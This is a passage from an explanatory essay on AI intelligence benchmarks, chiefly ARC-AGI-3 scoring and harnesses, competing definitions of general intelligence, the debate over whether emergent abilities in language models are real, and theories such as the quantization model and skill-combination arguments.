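The scoring is also new. It compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). An agent that completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline scores 100 per cent. Because the games have no instructions, an agent has to act to get information, so this is the closest any version of ARC has come to measuring E. The score still covers only the experience gained after the game starts.

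The best verified score was 0.51 per cent at launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78 per cent in July. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to memory. The official *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, discarded the model's reasoning between moves. The score tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can continue using it.

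A chess player who had to leave the room after every move, forgot everything, and came back to a page of notes would play worse than usual, but it would be odd to blame her capacity to learn. But a harness can also contain so much help that its author deserves the credit for the result. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and plan with it. With two of Anthropic's models, it scored about 99 per cent on the public games.

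Chollet responded by banning harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports results with both a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes, and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
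|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's test run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. Higher reasoning effort often reduced the cost. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort scored only 38.6 per cent and cost $48,000, because it took more actions and each action required another call to the model.

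Which column measures the model's learning capacity depends on what one counts as part of the system. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count an agent as learning from experience if it changes its "internal or external states" in pursuit of a goal. By that standard, saving notes to a file and preserving reasoning both count as learning. The adapter column also seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their own thoughts between moves.

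### Did the models learn to learn?

The best models learn quickly within a game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Memorising can't explain this, because the games in the official test are hidden.

But keeping the games hidden only prevents a model from memorising those particular games. A developer can still train it on thousands of similar ones, and it may then start the test with good guesses about what a key, a door or a counter looks like. This training raises P and lowers GD, so the formula's value could stay flat or even fall while the ARC score rises to 100 per cent.

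There is some evidence that this sort of preparation happens. ARC Prize (2025) found that a model used ARC's colour scheme correctly in its reasoning when the prompt had given it only numbers, which suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agents learn each game only through their context and their own files, with no change to their parameters during the test. That looks like learning in Ivan's sense, but one submitted version used parameters that reinforcement learning had already adjusted.

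The drop in scores at each new version supports the same conclusion. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid and the same core knowledge as ARC-AGI-1, so a model that had become a good general learner on the first should have done reasonably well on the second. But o3's score fell from at least 75 per cent to about 3 per cent. This comparison is a little rough because the tested and released versions of o3 were not identical. The drop at ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence because the standard harness lowered the scores.

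Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that gets little preparation. It starts from random parameters and trains for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone, including the example pairs of the puzzles it will have to solve. It scores 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Setting aside language models and systems that use large amounts of synthetic data, Vakde considers the benchmark unsolved as a test of data efficiency. By December 2026 a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so there is progress on that version of the problem too.

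"Learning capacity emerged" and "developers trained for the proxy" may both be true. Natural selection trained humans to learn, over a very long time and with enormous resources, and we still consider Ivan's ability to learn real. Reinforcement learning on many games could likewise produce a real ability to learn games, but it is unclear how far that ability would extend. A model that learns any grid game in fewer actions than a person, but needs a million examples to learn a new kind of paperwork, would have a useful capability and would still fall short of what Chollet set out to measure. ARC scores can't distinguish this model from one that learns everything quickly.

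A cleaner test would give models a harness with memory and score them on the day a new version comes out, before developers can prepare for it. The next opportunity is ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, put forward a goal that also emphasizes learning but doesn't set human ability as the target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. It measures such a system by how quickly it learns new tasks.

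Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" because they think humans are specialists. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, and it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him. When LeCun made this argument in public in December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so in practice people can learn only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Both claims could be true, because Hassabis's claim assumes ideal conditions.

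Goldfeder and colleagues describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, but a system can adapt quickly without learning efficiently. Suppose a program masters a new board game in an afternoon by playing ten million games against itself. It has adapted very quickly, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite self-play approvingly as a way to exceed human ability. Chollet's formula would count the information in those games as experience, so it could rank the program below a person who took a month and played two hundred games.

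Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can assess definitions based on results. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and testing that would take an endless list of jobs. The researchers say adaptation has an obvious metric. Someone who defines intelligence by results can reply that this metric needs the same list. To show that a system can quickly learn any important task, testers must choose the tasks, set a standard for each, and check whether the system has met it. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't say how to decide which tasks are important.

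Those who judge intelligence by results have a better reply to Chollet. His argument works because developers can train a model to be skilled at a task if they already have the solutions or can generate them by brute practice. They can't do this so easily with a problem that nobody has solved. When GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem in graph theory, neither its developers nor its training data could have supplied the proof. The proof was therefore evidence of generalisation, and it came from a model that was scoring 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. It doesn't show how much training the model needed, so the denominator in Chollet's measure is still unknown. But anyone who had relied on the ARC score alone would have badly underestimated what the model could work out.

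## Emergent abilities: what the definition requires and whether the jumps are real

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports how three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored on three-digit addition. The model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone who had seen only the first two results would hardly have predicted the third. Researchers call such an ability *emergent*, but they disagree about what the word requires and whether the jumps are real. Whether they are real matters to anyone who tests small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do, especially if the ability is dangerous.

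### Four definitions

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They looked for tasks on which models score no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, three families of models scored near chance at around 10 billion parameters but much better at 70 to 280 billion. The definition also covers techniques, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which began to help only at around 100 billion parameters.

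Skills that improve steadily with model size aren't emergent, however impressive they are. Skills that models of every size lack aren't emergent either, though a larger model may later show them. For example, the Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and 540 billion parameters.

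"Smaller" and "larger" are also imprecise terms. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that if developers had only ever built very large models, those models would have the same abilities, but nobody could call them emergent because there would be no smaller models for comparison.

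Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, define emergence by training loss instead of model size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition works better for small models trained on a lot of good text. LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters. But loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so losses from different developers are not directly comparable. The definition also suits only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, because reinforcement learning may later add an ability without lowering that loss.

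A third usage calls an ability emergent if developers did not explicitly train for it. Researchers have applied it to analogies and legal reasoning, whether or not these abilities arrived suddenly. But the word "explicitly" is ambiguous. The first stage of training explicitly rewards only predicting the next token, so even grammar would count as emergent. Yet the training text contains many worked sums, so one could fairly say that the network did train on addition. The definition clearly excludes abilities that developers target with reinforcement learning, which now include a good deal of programming and mathematics.

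The fourth definition comes from the study of complex systems, and it concerns what happens inside the model. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and a few other quantities, without following any single molecule. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "emergence" for systems whose new organisation permits a shorter description of this kind. They list five signs and expect at least some of them to be present:

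- scaling, when the organisation arises as the system grows
- criticality, when it arises abruptly
- compression, when the system works with a condensed version of its information
- novel bases, when it finds a small set of building blocks from which to make the rest
- generalisation, when what it learns on one task helps with others

Their most interesting candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. They didn't compare networks of different sizes, so this doesn't show emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense. Krakauer and colleagues don't think it has been proven to show emergence in their own sense either. Another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

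They also deny that a jump is enough. A program may do nothing useful until its programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of work from physics to sociology, similarly finds that nobody has established abrupt change as necessary or sufficient. He requires only novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. This is much easier to satisfy. No single artificial neuron can add three-digit numbers, so a network's ability to add them would count as emergent, as would every other skill its individual neurons lack.

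### How a steady gain can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

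| Accuracy per token | Expected mistakes per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first and second rows, the number of mistakes per answer falls by three, but the score rises by only 11 percentage points. Between the third and fourth, it falls by less than one, and the score rises by 55 points. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability.

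The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look much less mysterious. If each sum has a three-digit answer and errors in the digits are independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right. Anyone who had plotted the per-digit accuracy of the two smaller models would have expected a larger one to do well.

Multiple-choice questions have short answers, so jumps in their scores need a different explanation. The usual score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.24 to 0.26 while the most likely wrong option stays at 0.25, the score for that question goes from zero to one. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps even though the probabilities have barely changed.

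Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When an answer had four or five digits, the percentage of fully correct answers jumped with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth. They also gave the models more questions, and even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

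They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand. This figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all the tasks used those two rules, which are obvious choices for short answers. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models, using tasks where its multiple-choice scores had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the *Brier score*, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

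Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained image networks of increasing size to compress pictures and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly. When they counted only pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, a sudden new "ability" appeared. This is convincing evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump without help from the model, though it can't tell us how often that has happened with language models. Luck may explain some other cases. BIG-Bench offers about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, or 88,000 combinations, and a few would probably look like jumps by chance. (The paper puts the total at around a million, which is too high.)

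The formula's weakest assumption is that mistakes are independent. A model that has learned a treaty's name will tend to get all the name's tokens right, and one that hasn't will tend to get most of them wrong. If mistakes always came together like this, an accuracy of 0.5 per token would mean that half the answers were entirely right, and the scoring rule would create no jump. The explanation therefore works better for long sums than for recalling facts. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are probably illusions, not that language models can't have them.

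### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues provide the best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them at regular intervals on twelve sets of questions in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their sizes.

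On eight of the sets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two multiple-choice exams and two sets of school maths problems), scores stayed around chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the network typically gives the true next token a probability of about 0.11.

A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. As an invented example, suppose the loss is 1.7 + 1/√N for a model with N billion parameters and a fixed amount of training text. A model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.7, one with 4 billion has 2.2, and one with 16 billion has 1.95. The loss falls smoothly, but no model below 4 billion parameters reaches the loss of 2.2 needed to show any skill at the exams. This is why the definitions based on size and on loss often classify the same abilities as emergent.

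Du and colleagues then scored the two exams by the probability a model gave to the right option instead of by the usual marks. That measure is continuous, so by Schaeffer and colleagues' argument the threshold should have disappeared, but it remained. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues explain this with two hypothetical models that ignore the question. On a four-option exam where each letter is right equally often, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 scores 1.5, and a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve without any gain in knowledge of the subject. Only scores below 0.75 indicate such knowledge, and models reached those only after the threshold.

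They make the same objection to the LaMDA result. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat an uninformed guesser on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues show, although the calculation relies on a guess about how the scores were adjusted for the number of answer options.

The exam format doesn't seem to explain the threshold, because RACE, a reading comprehension test, has a similar format and scores on it rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies the text that contains the answer while the exams require outside knowledge. But the exam scores stay flat and then climb gradually rather than jumping. This supports the claim that some abilities are absent at first and present later more than the claim that they arrive all at once.

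Smaller experiments give similar results. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models learned to recall earlier sequences and continue them. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but models of nearly every size gained each skill at about the same loss. They could continue a recalled sequence once loss fell to about 0.1, but could restart it correctly only once loss fell to about 0.065. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of all-or-nothing scores and uses continuous internal measures instead, but still finds abrupt changes. If that result holds up, abrupt changes aren't limited to large models.

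### When nine digits out of ten are worthless

If one digit of a ten-digit account number is wrong, a bank transfer fails or goes to the wrong person, and a computer program with one misplaced bracket may not run at all. In such cases users care about the all-or-nothing score, and a smoother measure may give credit for useless work. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think their finding fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

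Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, ask whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps on a binary measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The answer depends on what we use the word "emergent" to describe. If a capability is something a system can do to a stated standard, a model that goes from 0.1 per cent of answers right to 90 per cent has gained one, and changing the metric does not alter that. But if a finer measure rises smoothly, the jump gives no reason to think that anything abrupt happened inside the model.

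The jump may also have been predictable. Small changes in per-token accuracy matter more on longer tasks. If a task requires 100 correct tokens, an accuracy of 0.99 per token gives a success rate of 37 per cent, and 0.999 gives 90 per cent. A developer who tracks per-token errors could see a change coming that will surprise anyone who watches only the final score.

Before the dispute began, Wei and colleagues checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They agreed that strict scoring could hide steady progress. However, they could not predict from the improving loss the model size at which scores would rise sharply. That prediction requires knowing how a given improvement in loss translates into completed tasks.

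### Learning from the examples in the prompt

Many of the tests on Wei and colleagues' list put a few solved examples in the prompt. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that this confuses having a new ability with making better use of the examples (in-context learning), since either could raise a larger model's score. After more than 1,000 experiments, they concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the argument, in-context learning improves predictably with model size. Instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions, also helps larger models do what a prompt asks.

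This would account for many separate surprises with one general skill, and explain why scores on unrelated tasks often rise at similar model sizes. It is clearly the right explanation for the invented language in which "rel" becomes "rell", because the examples contain all the information the task requires. It explains addition less completely, because two solved sums show a model what sort of answer to give but not how to carry a digit. The model must have learned to carry during training, and the examples only help it apply what it learned. Lu and colleagues allow for this by including memory, although "memory" then has to cover a method as well as facts.

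In-context learning is also largely absent in very small models, so it may itself be emergent on Wei and colleagues' definition. The explanation is therefore a better argument against many separate hidden abilities than against emergence. It would even make the result more important to someone interested in learning capacity, because it would mean that a way of learning grew with size.

### Training the same model twice

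Training is expensive, so charts of emergent abilities usually show one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small networks of each size that differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as a network's starting parameters. On some tasks, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. Larger networks learned it more often.

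Suppose 10 per cent of small networks, 50 per cent of medium ones and 90 per cent of large ones learn a task. A researcher who trains one network of each size has an 81 per cent chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. The medium one will either fail or succeed, so the chart will show a sudden jump, and a second researcher may find it at a different size. Each network has either learned the task or not, so the scoring rule didn't create the jump, even though the probability of learning rises smoothly with size. Most of this evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks, and anyone is unlikely to train many copies of a leading commercial model to check.

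Researchers have made some progress in predicting jumps. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues let a small model try each problem repeatedly until it succeeds. They can then measure a success rate as low as one in 10,000, instead of recording it as zero, and extrapolate from it to larger models. This works only if the small model occasionally succeeds.

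In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues give small models extra training on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size. They vary the amount of extra training and extrapolate to what would happen with none. In some cases they could predict whether a model with up to four times as much training computation would have the ability. But GPT-3's largest model took about 13 times as much computation as the 13-billion-parameter one, so their method might not have predicted the jump in addition scores between the two. Both methods also require someone to choose the task first, so neither can predict an ability that nobody thought to test.

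Abilities have also become harder to predict because size and loss no longer determine what a system can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, notes that learning while the model is in use plays a growing part. A new harness alone can also turn failure into success, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Such an ability appears without any change in size or training loss, so neither Wei and colleagues' definition nor Du and colleagues' covers it.

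### More with less

For Krakauer and colleagues, even an undeniable jump in capability would not be evidence of intelligence. They distinguish emergent capability from *emergent intelligence*, which means using compact internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy and with little modification. Their example is the inverse-square law, by which a force or intensity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists have used it for gravity, electric charge and sound. A pocket calculator contains many clever methods, but adding more would not make it intelligent, because it can't notice that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose.

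Krakauer and colleagues describe the difference as doing "more with less" instead of "more with more". They think language models have at best done more with more. These models have enormous numbers of parameters, developers have aimed them at benchmark after benchmark, and they use a great deal of energy. Researchers who trace how a model reaches an answer often find a tangle of mechanisms even for simple questions. Krakauer and colleagues think tests of a model's behaviour can't show whether it does more with less, because it might pass by recalling similar examples.

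Krakauer and colleagues contrast this with how people learn from instruction. Monkeys and humans can both learn two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols by trial and error. As they learn, neurons in the hippocampus develop a pattern of activity that reflects which set is in use. Humans, unlike monkeys, can also acquire this pattern within minutes from a spoken explanation. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change in a language model.

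Some parts of the argument are stronger than others. In-context learning at least looks like learning from an explanation, though its effect is temporary. The comparison with calculators has also become harder to defend since GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, although the proof is not evidence of economy, which is what Krakauer and colleagues care about. Their position is close to Chollet's, but they also want to look inside the system and find the compact idea.

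### Surgeons, chess masters and a fortress

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human intelligence would fail this test. He first cites a 1980 experiment in which participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army among several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to do so would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version, only 3 of 15 participants found it without a hint that the story was relevant.

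Experts don't seem to transfer their skills much better. Kilov cites a study in which surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a surgical simulator, and another in which radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced one they knew. Kilov concludes that experts usually appear flexible because they have stored so many specific patterns, which is "more with more".

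He makes a similar argument about great scientists. Among people who try many ideas, a few will have several successes by luck. He compares this to coin tossing and estimates that if 10,000 people each tossed a coin twenty times, about ten would get fifteen or more heads. The true figure is about 200, which strengthens his argument. But the comparison shows only that luck could produce a string of discoveries, and he accepts that the inverse-square law is a real example of a unifying idea.

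Kilov argues that if brittle, specialised expertise counts as intelligence in people, it should count in machines too. He imagines general AI as an "archipelago of experts", with millions of separate modules that read scans, plan deliveries or interpret contracts, and no common principles connecting them. He thinks current language models already work somewhat like this. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, although Drexler put more emphasis on how the collection would develop new services.

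Kilov's evidence is a good reason not to define intelligence by its rarest achievements, but the tumour experiment also supports the other side. When researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, all of them solved the problem in one version, and 76 per cent found a complete or partial solution in another. People often fail to notice an analogy, but a one-sentence hint helps most of them use it. This is very close to the learning from instruction that Krakauer and colleagues describe.

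Most of his examples also concern people who have finished training, so they illustrate existing skills more than the ability to gain new ones. A surgeon's skill may not transfer to accounting, but the same person could have become an accountant with a few years of study. Similarly, a radiologist who is no better than anyone else at finding Waldo could probably improve a good deal after a few evenings of practice. A set of separate, fixed modules could not learn new skills this way and, like the frozen model, would fall behind as the work changed.

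## How training can produce abilities it does not aim at

Training loss has no term for arithmetic or planning, yet Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities. A theory of why lower loss brings particular abilities would make loss a more trustworthy proxy, and might help developers predict which abilities will appear next. Researchers have proposed several such theories, which make quite different assumptions about what a network learns.

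### Skills learned one at a time

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call *quanta* after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a single fact or a method such as addition. Their model has three assumptions:

1. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, with nothing in between.
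2. It learns the quanta in order of how often they help it predict text.
3. These frequencies follow a power law, so the use of the kth quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1) for some positive number α.

If α is 1, use is proportional to 1/k², so the second skill is a quarter as useful as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as useful.

| Skills learned | Share of all use that the latest skill covers | Share of use not yet covered |
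|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

If we also assume that a missing skill always adds the same amount of loss wherever it is needed to predict the text, the loss that more learning could remove is proportional to the last column. The network learns each skill suddenly, but after the first few, each skill affects so few predictions that the total loss seems to fall smoothly. Learning ten times as many skills reduces the removable loss to about a tenth. For other values of α, the removable loss is roughly proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned.

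To relate skills to scale, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills. They also assume that learning a skill takes some minimum number of examples. If that minimum is 100, a network trained on a million samples can learn about 78 skills in the 1/k² example, because the 78th appears about 100 times. With 100 million samples it can learn about 780, so a hundred times as much data brings only ten times as many skills.

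If this model is right, total loss is a good proxy for how many skills a network has, but it gives little warning of any particular one. The hundredth skill could be the one that worries a regulator, and its arrival would hardly change the loss. Someone who could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text could use the model to place it in the order in which skills are learned and work out roughly what scale it requires.

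### Puzzles and real text

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on 500 artificial puzzles. Each input was a string of ones and zeros, part of which identified the puzzle to solve. The network had to determine whether the number of ones in three positions, which differed from puzzle to puzzle, was odd or even. Some puzzles came up much more often than others, following a power law. As the researchers increased the amount of data or the size of the network, the network learned to solve each puzzle fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. Because the researchers had built the data to fit the model's assumptions, this experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether language is like the puzzles.

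They then studied Pythia, a set of openly available language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. Loss fell by about 17 per cent with each tenfold increase in size, though the largest model did not fit this trend. Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

Michaud and colleagues call the second kind of token *polygenic*, by analogy with traits such as height that depend on many genes. They argue that predicting such a token takes several skills, which networks acquire at different sizes. This may be true, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because they can attribute a sudden drop in loss to one skill and a gradual drop to many. They acknowledge that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sudden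 drops may have been noise.

To look for the skills themselves, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. They calculated the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter for each token, then grouped tokens with similar slopes, assuming that the model used the same mechanism to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continued a sequence. According to the theory, the group sizes should have followed a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

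Under the model, making a network ten times as large removes 17 per cent of the removable loss if the exponent is −1.08, but about 42 per cent if it is −1.24. A measurement that can't distinguish between these exponents is therefore only weak support.

Later theoretical work is divided on the model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, which supports the third assumption. But in the paper's own model, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which contradicts the idea that they learn each skill whole, one after another. If learning is gradual, a developer would have a better chance of predicting an ability, because smaller models would already have part of it.

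Michaud and colleagues also treated skills as independent, though they thought that some probably depend on others. Ivan, for instance, could not have learned integration without algebra. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language* (2024) arranges skills in levels, where higher-level skills require lower-level ones. It represents the skills on a level as points in a random network, and emergence as the moment when most of them join into one large connected group, so that the model can combine them.

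In a large random network, such a group appears suddenly. If each skill has an average of 0.9 links to others, the network consists of small fragments. At 1.5 links, 58 per cent of the skills belong to a single group, and at 3 links, 94 per cent do. A steady increase in links can therefore produce a sharp rise in ability. Performance on a task that draws on several levels is an average of several of these curves, so it rises more gradually. This may explain why only some abilities improve suddenly, although nobody can count the links in a real model.

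### More combinations than texts

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that loss falls with scale and ask what a model with a lower loss must be able to do. They do not try to describe how a network learns.

Much of the loss is unavoidable because people could continue almost any sentence in more than one way. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the loss on new text is about

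L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms are the *excess loss*, which a perfect model would not have. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.10. Multiplying both by ten lowers it to 1.86, a drop of only 12 per cent, but the excess loss halves from 0.49 to 0.25. Anyone who looks only at the total will underestimate how much the model has improved.

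Arora and Goyal then connect excess loss to understanding. They use an old example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a probability of one half, its loss on that answer is ln 2, or about 0.69. All of this loss is excess, because a human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's errors on suitable multiple-choice questions about a text closely track its excess loss on the text. They prove that such questions exist, but the questions in the proof are artificial ones about which of two lists contains the next word.

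Arora and Goyal assume that understanding each piece of text takes several skills, which some unknown process picks at random. A model's competence at a pair of skills is the share of questions it gets right on texts that need both.

Simple averaging explains much of what follows. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of all questions wrong, and every pair of skills is equally common. The average error over all pairs must also be 10 per cent, so at most a fifth of the pairs can have an error of 50 per cent or more. The same is true of sets of four. As the overall error falls, fewer combinations can have a high error. Arora and Goyal use the mathematics of random graphs to show, more precisely, that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

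But there are far too many combinations of skills for the training text to include them all. Ten thousand skills make about 416 trillion sets of four. Even if every token in a training text of 1.4 trillion tokens completed a new set, the text would contain only about one set in 300. A model that is competent at even a tenth of the sets must have learned to combine skills in most of those sets without seeing them combined in training. If this is right, training on next-token prediction can produce a vast number of abilities that no training text required.

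The theory's weak point is its assumption that texts mix skills at random. The formula uses loss on new text. If new texts mostly contain new combinations of skills, then doing well on them already means doing well on new combinations, and the theory doesn't explain how the network does this. Real writing also repeats the same combinations more often than random mixing would. A contract needs legal vocabulary and careful cross-references but almost never irony, so a model could have a very low loss on contracts and still be unable to write an ironic one. The result describes performance averaged over combinations, weighted by how often each occurs, so it can't guarantee good performance on any particular one. Arora and Goyal also note that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat in their performance on tasks.

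### Five skills in one short text

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. The tester picks a few skills at random from a list and asks a model to write text that uses all of them. For example, the tester might ask for two sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, a false dilemma and a circular argument.

A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five. If each skill appeared in one short passage in a hundred, independently of the others, five particular skills would appear together in only one passage in 10 billion. GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills. Yu and colleagues concluded from calculations like this that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training. Their conclusion is plausible, but skills are not independent. Irony and exaggeration, for example, often appear together, so some sets of five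 are much more common than the calculation suggests.

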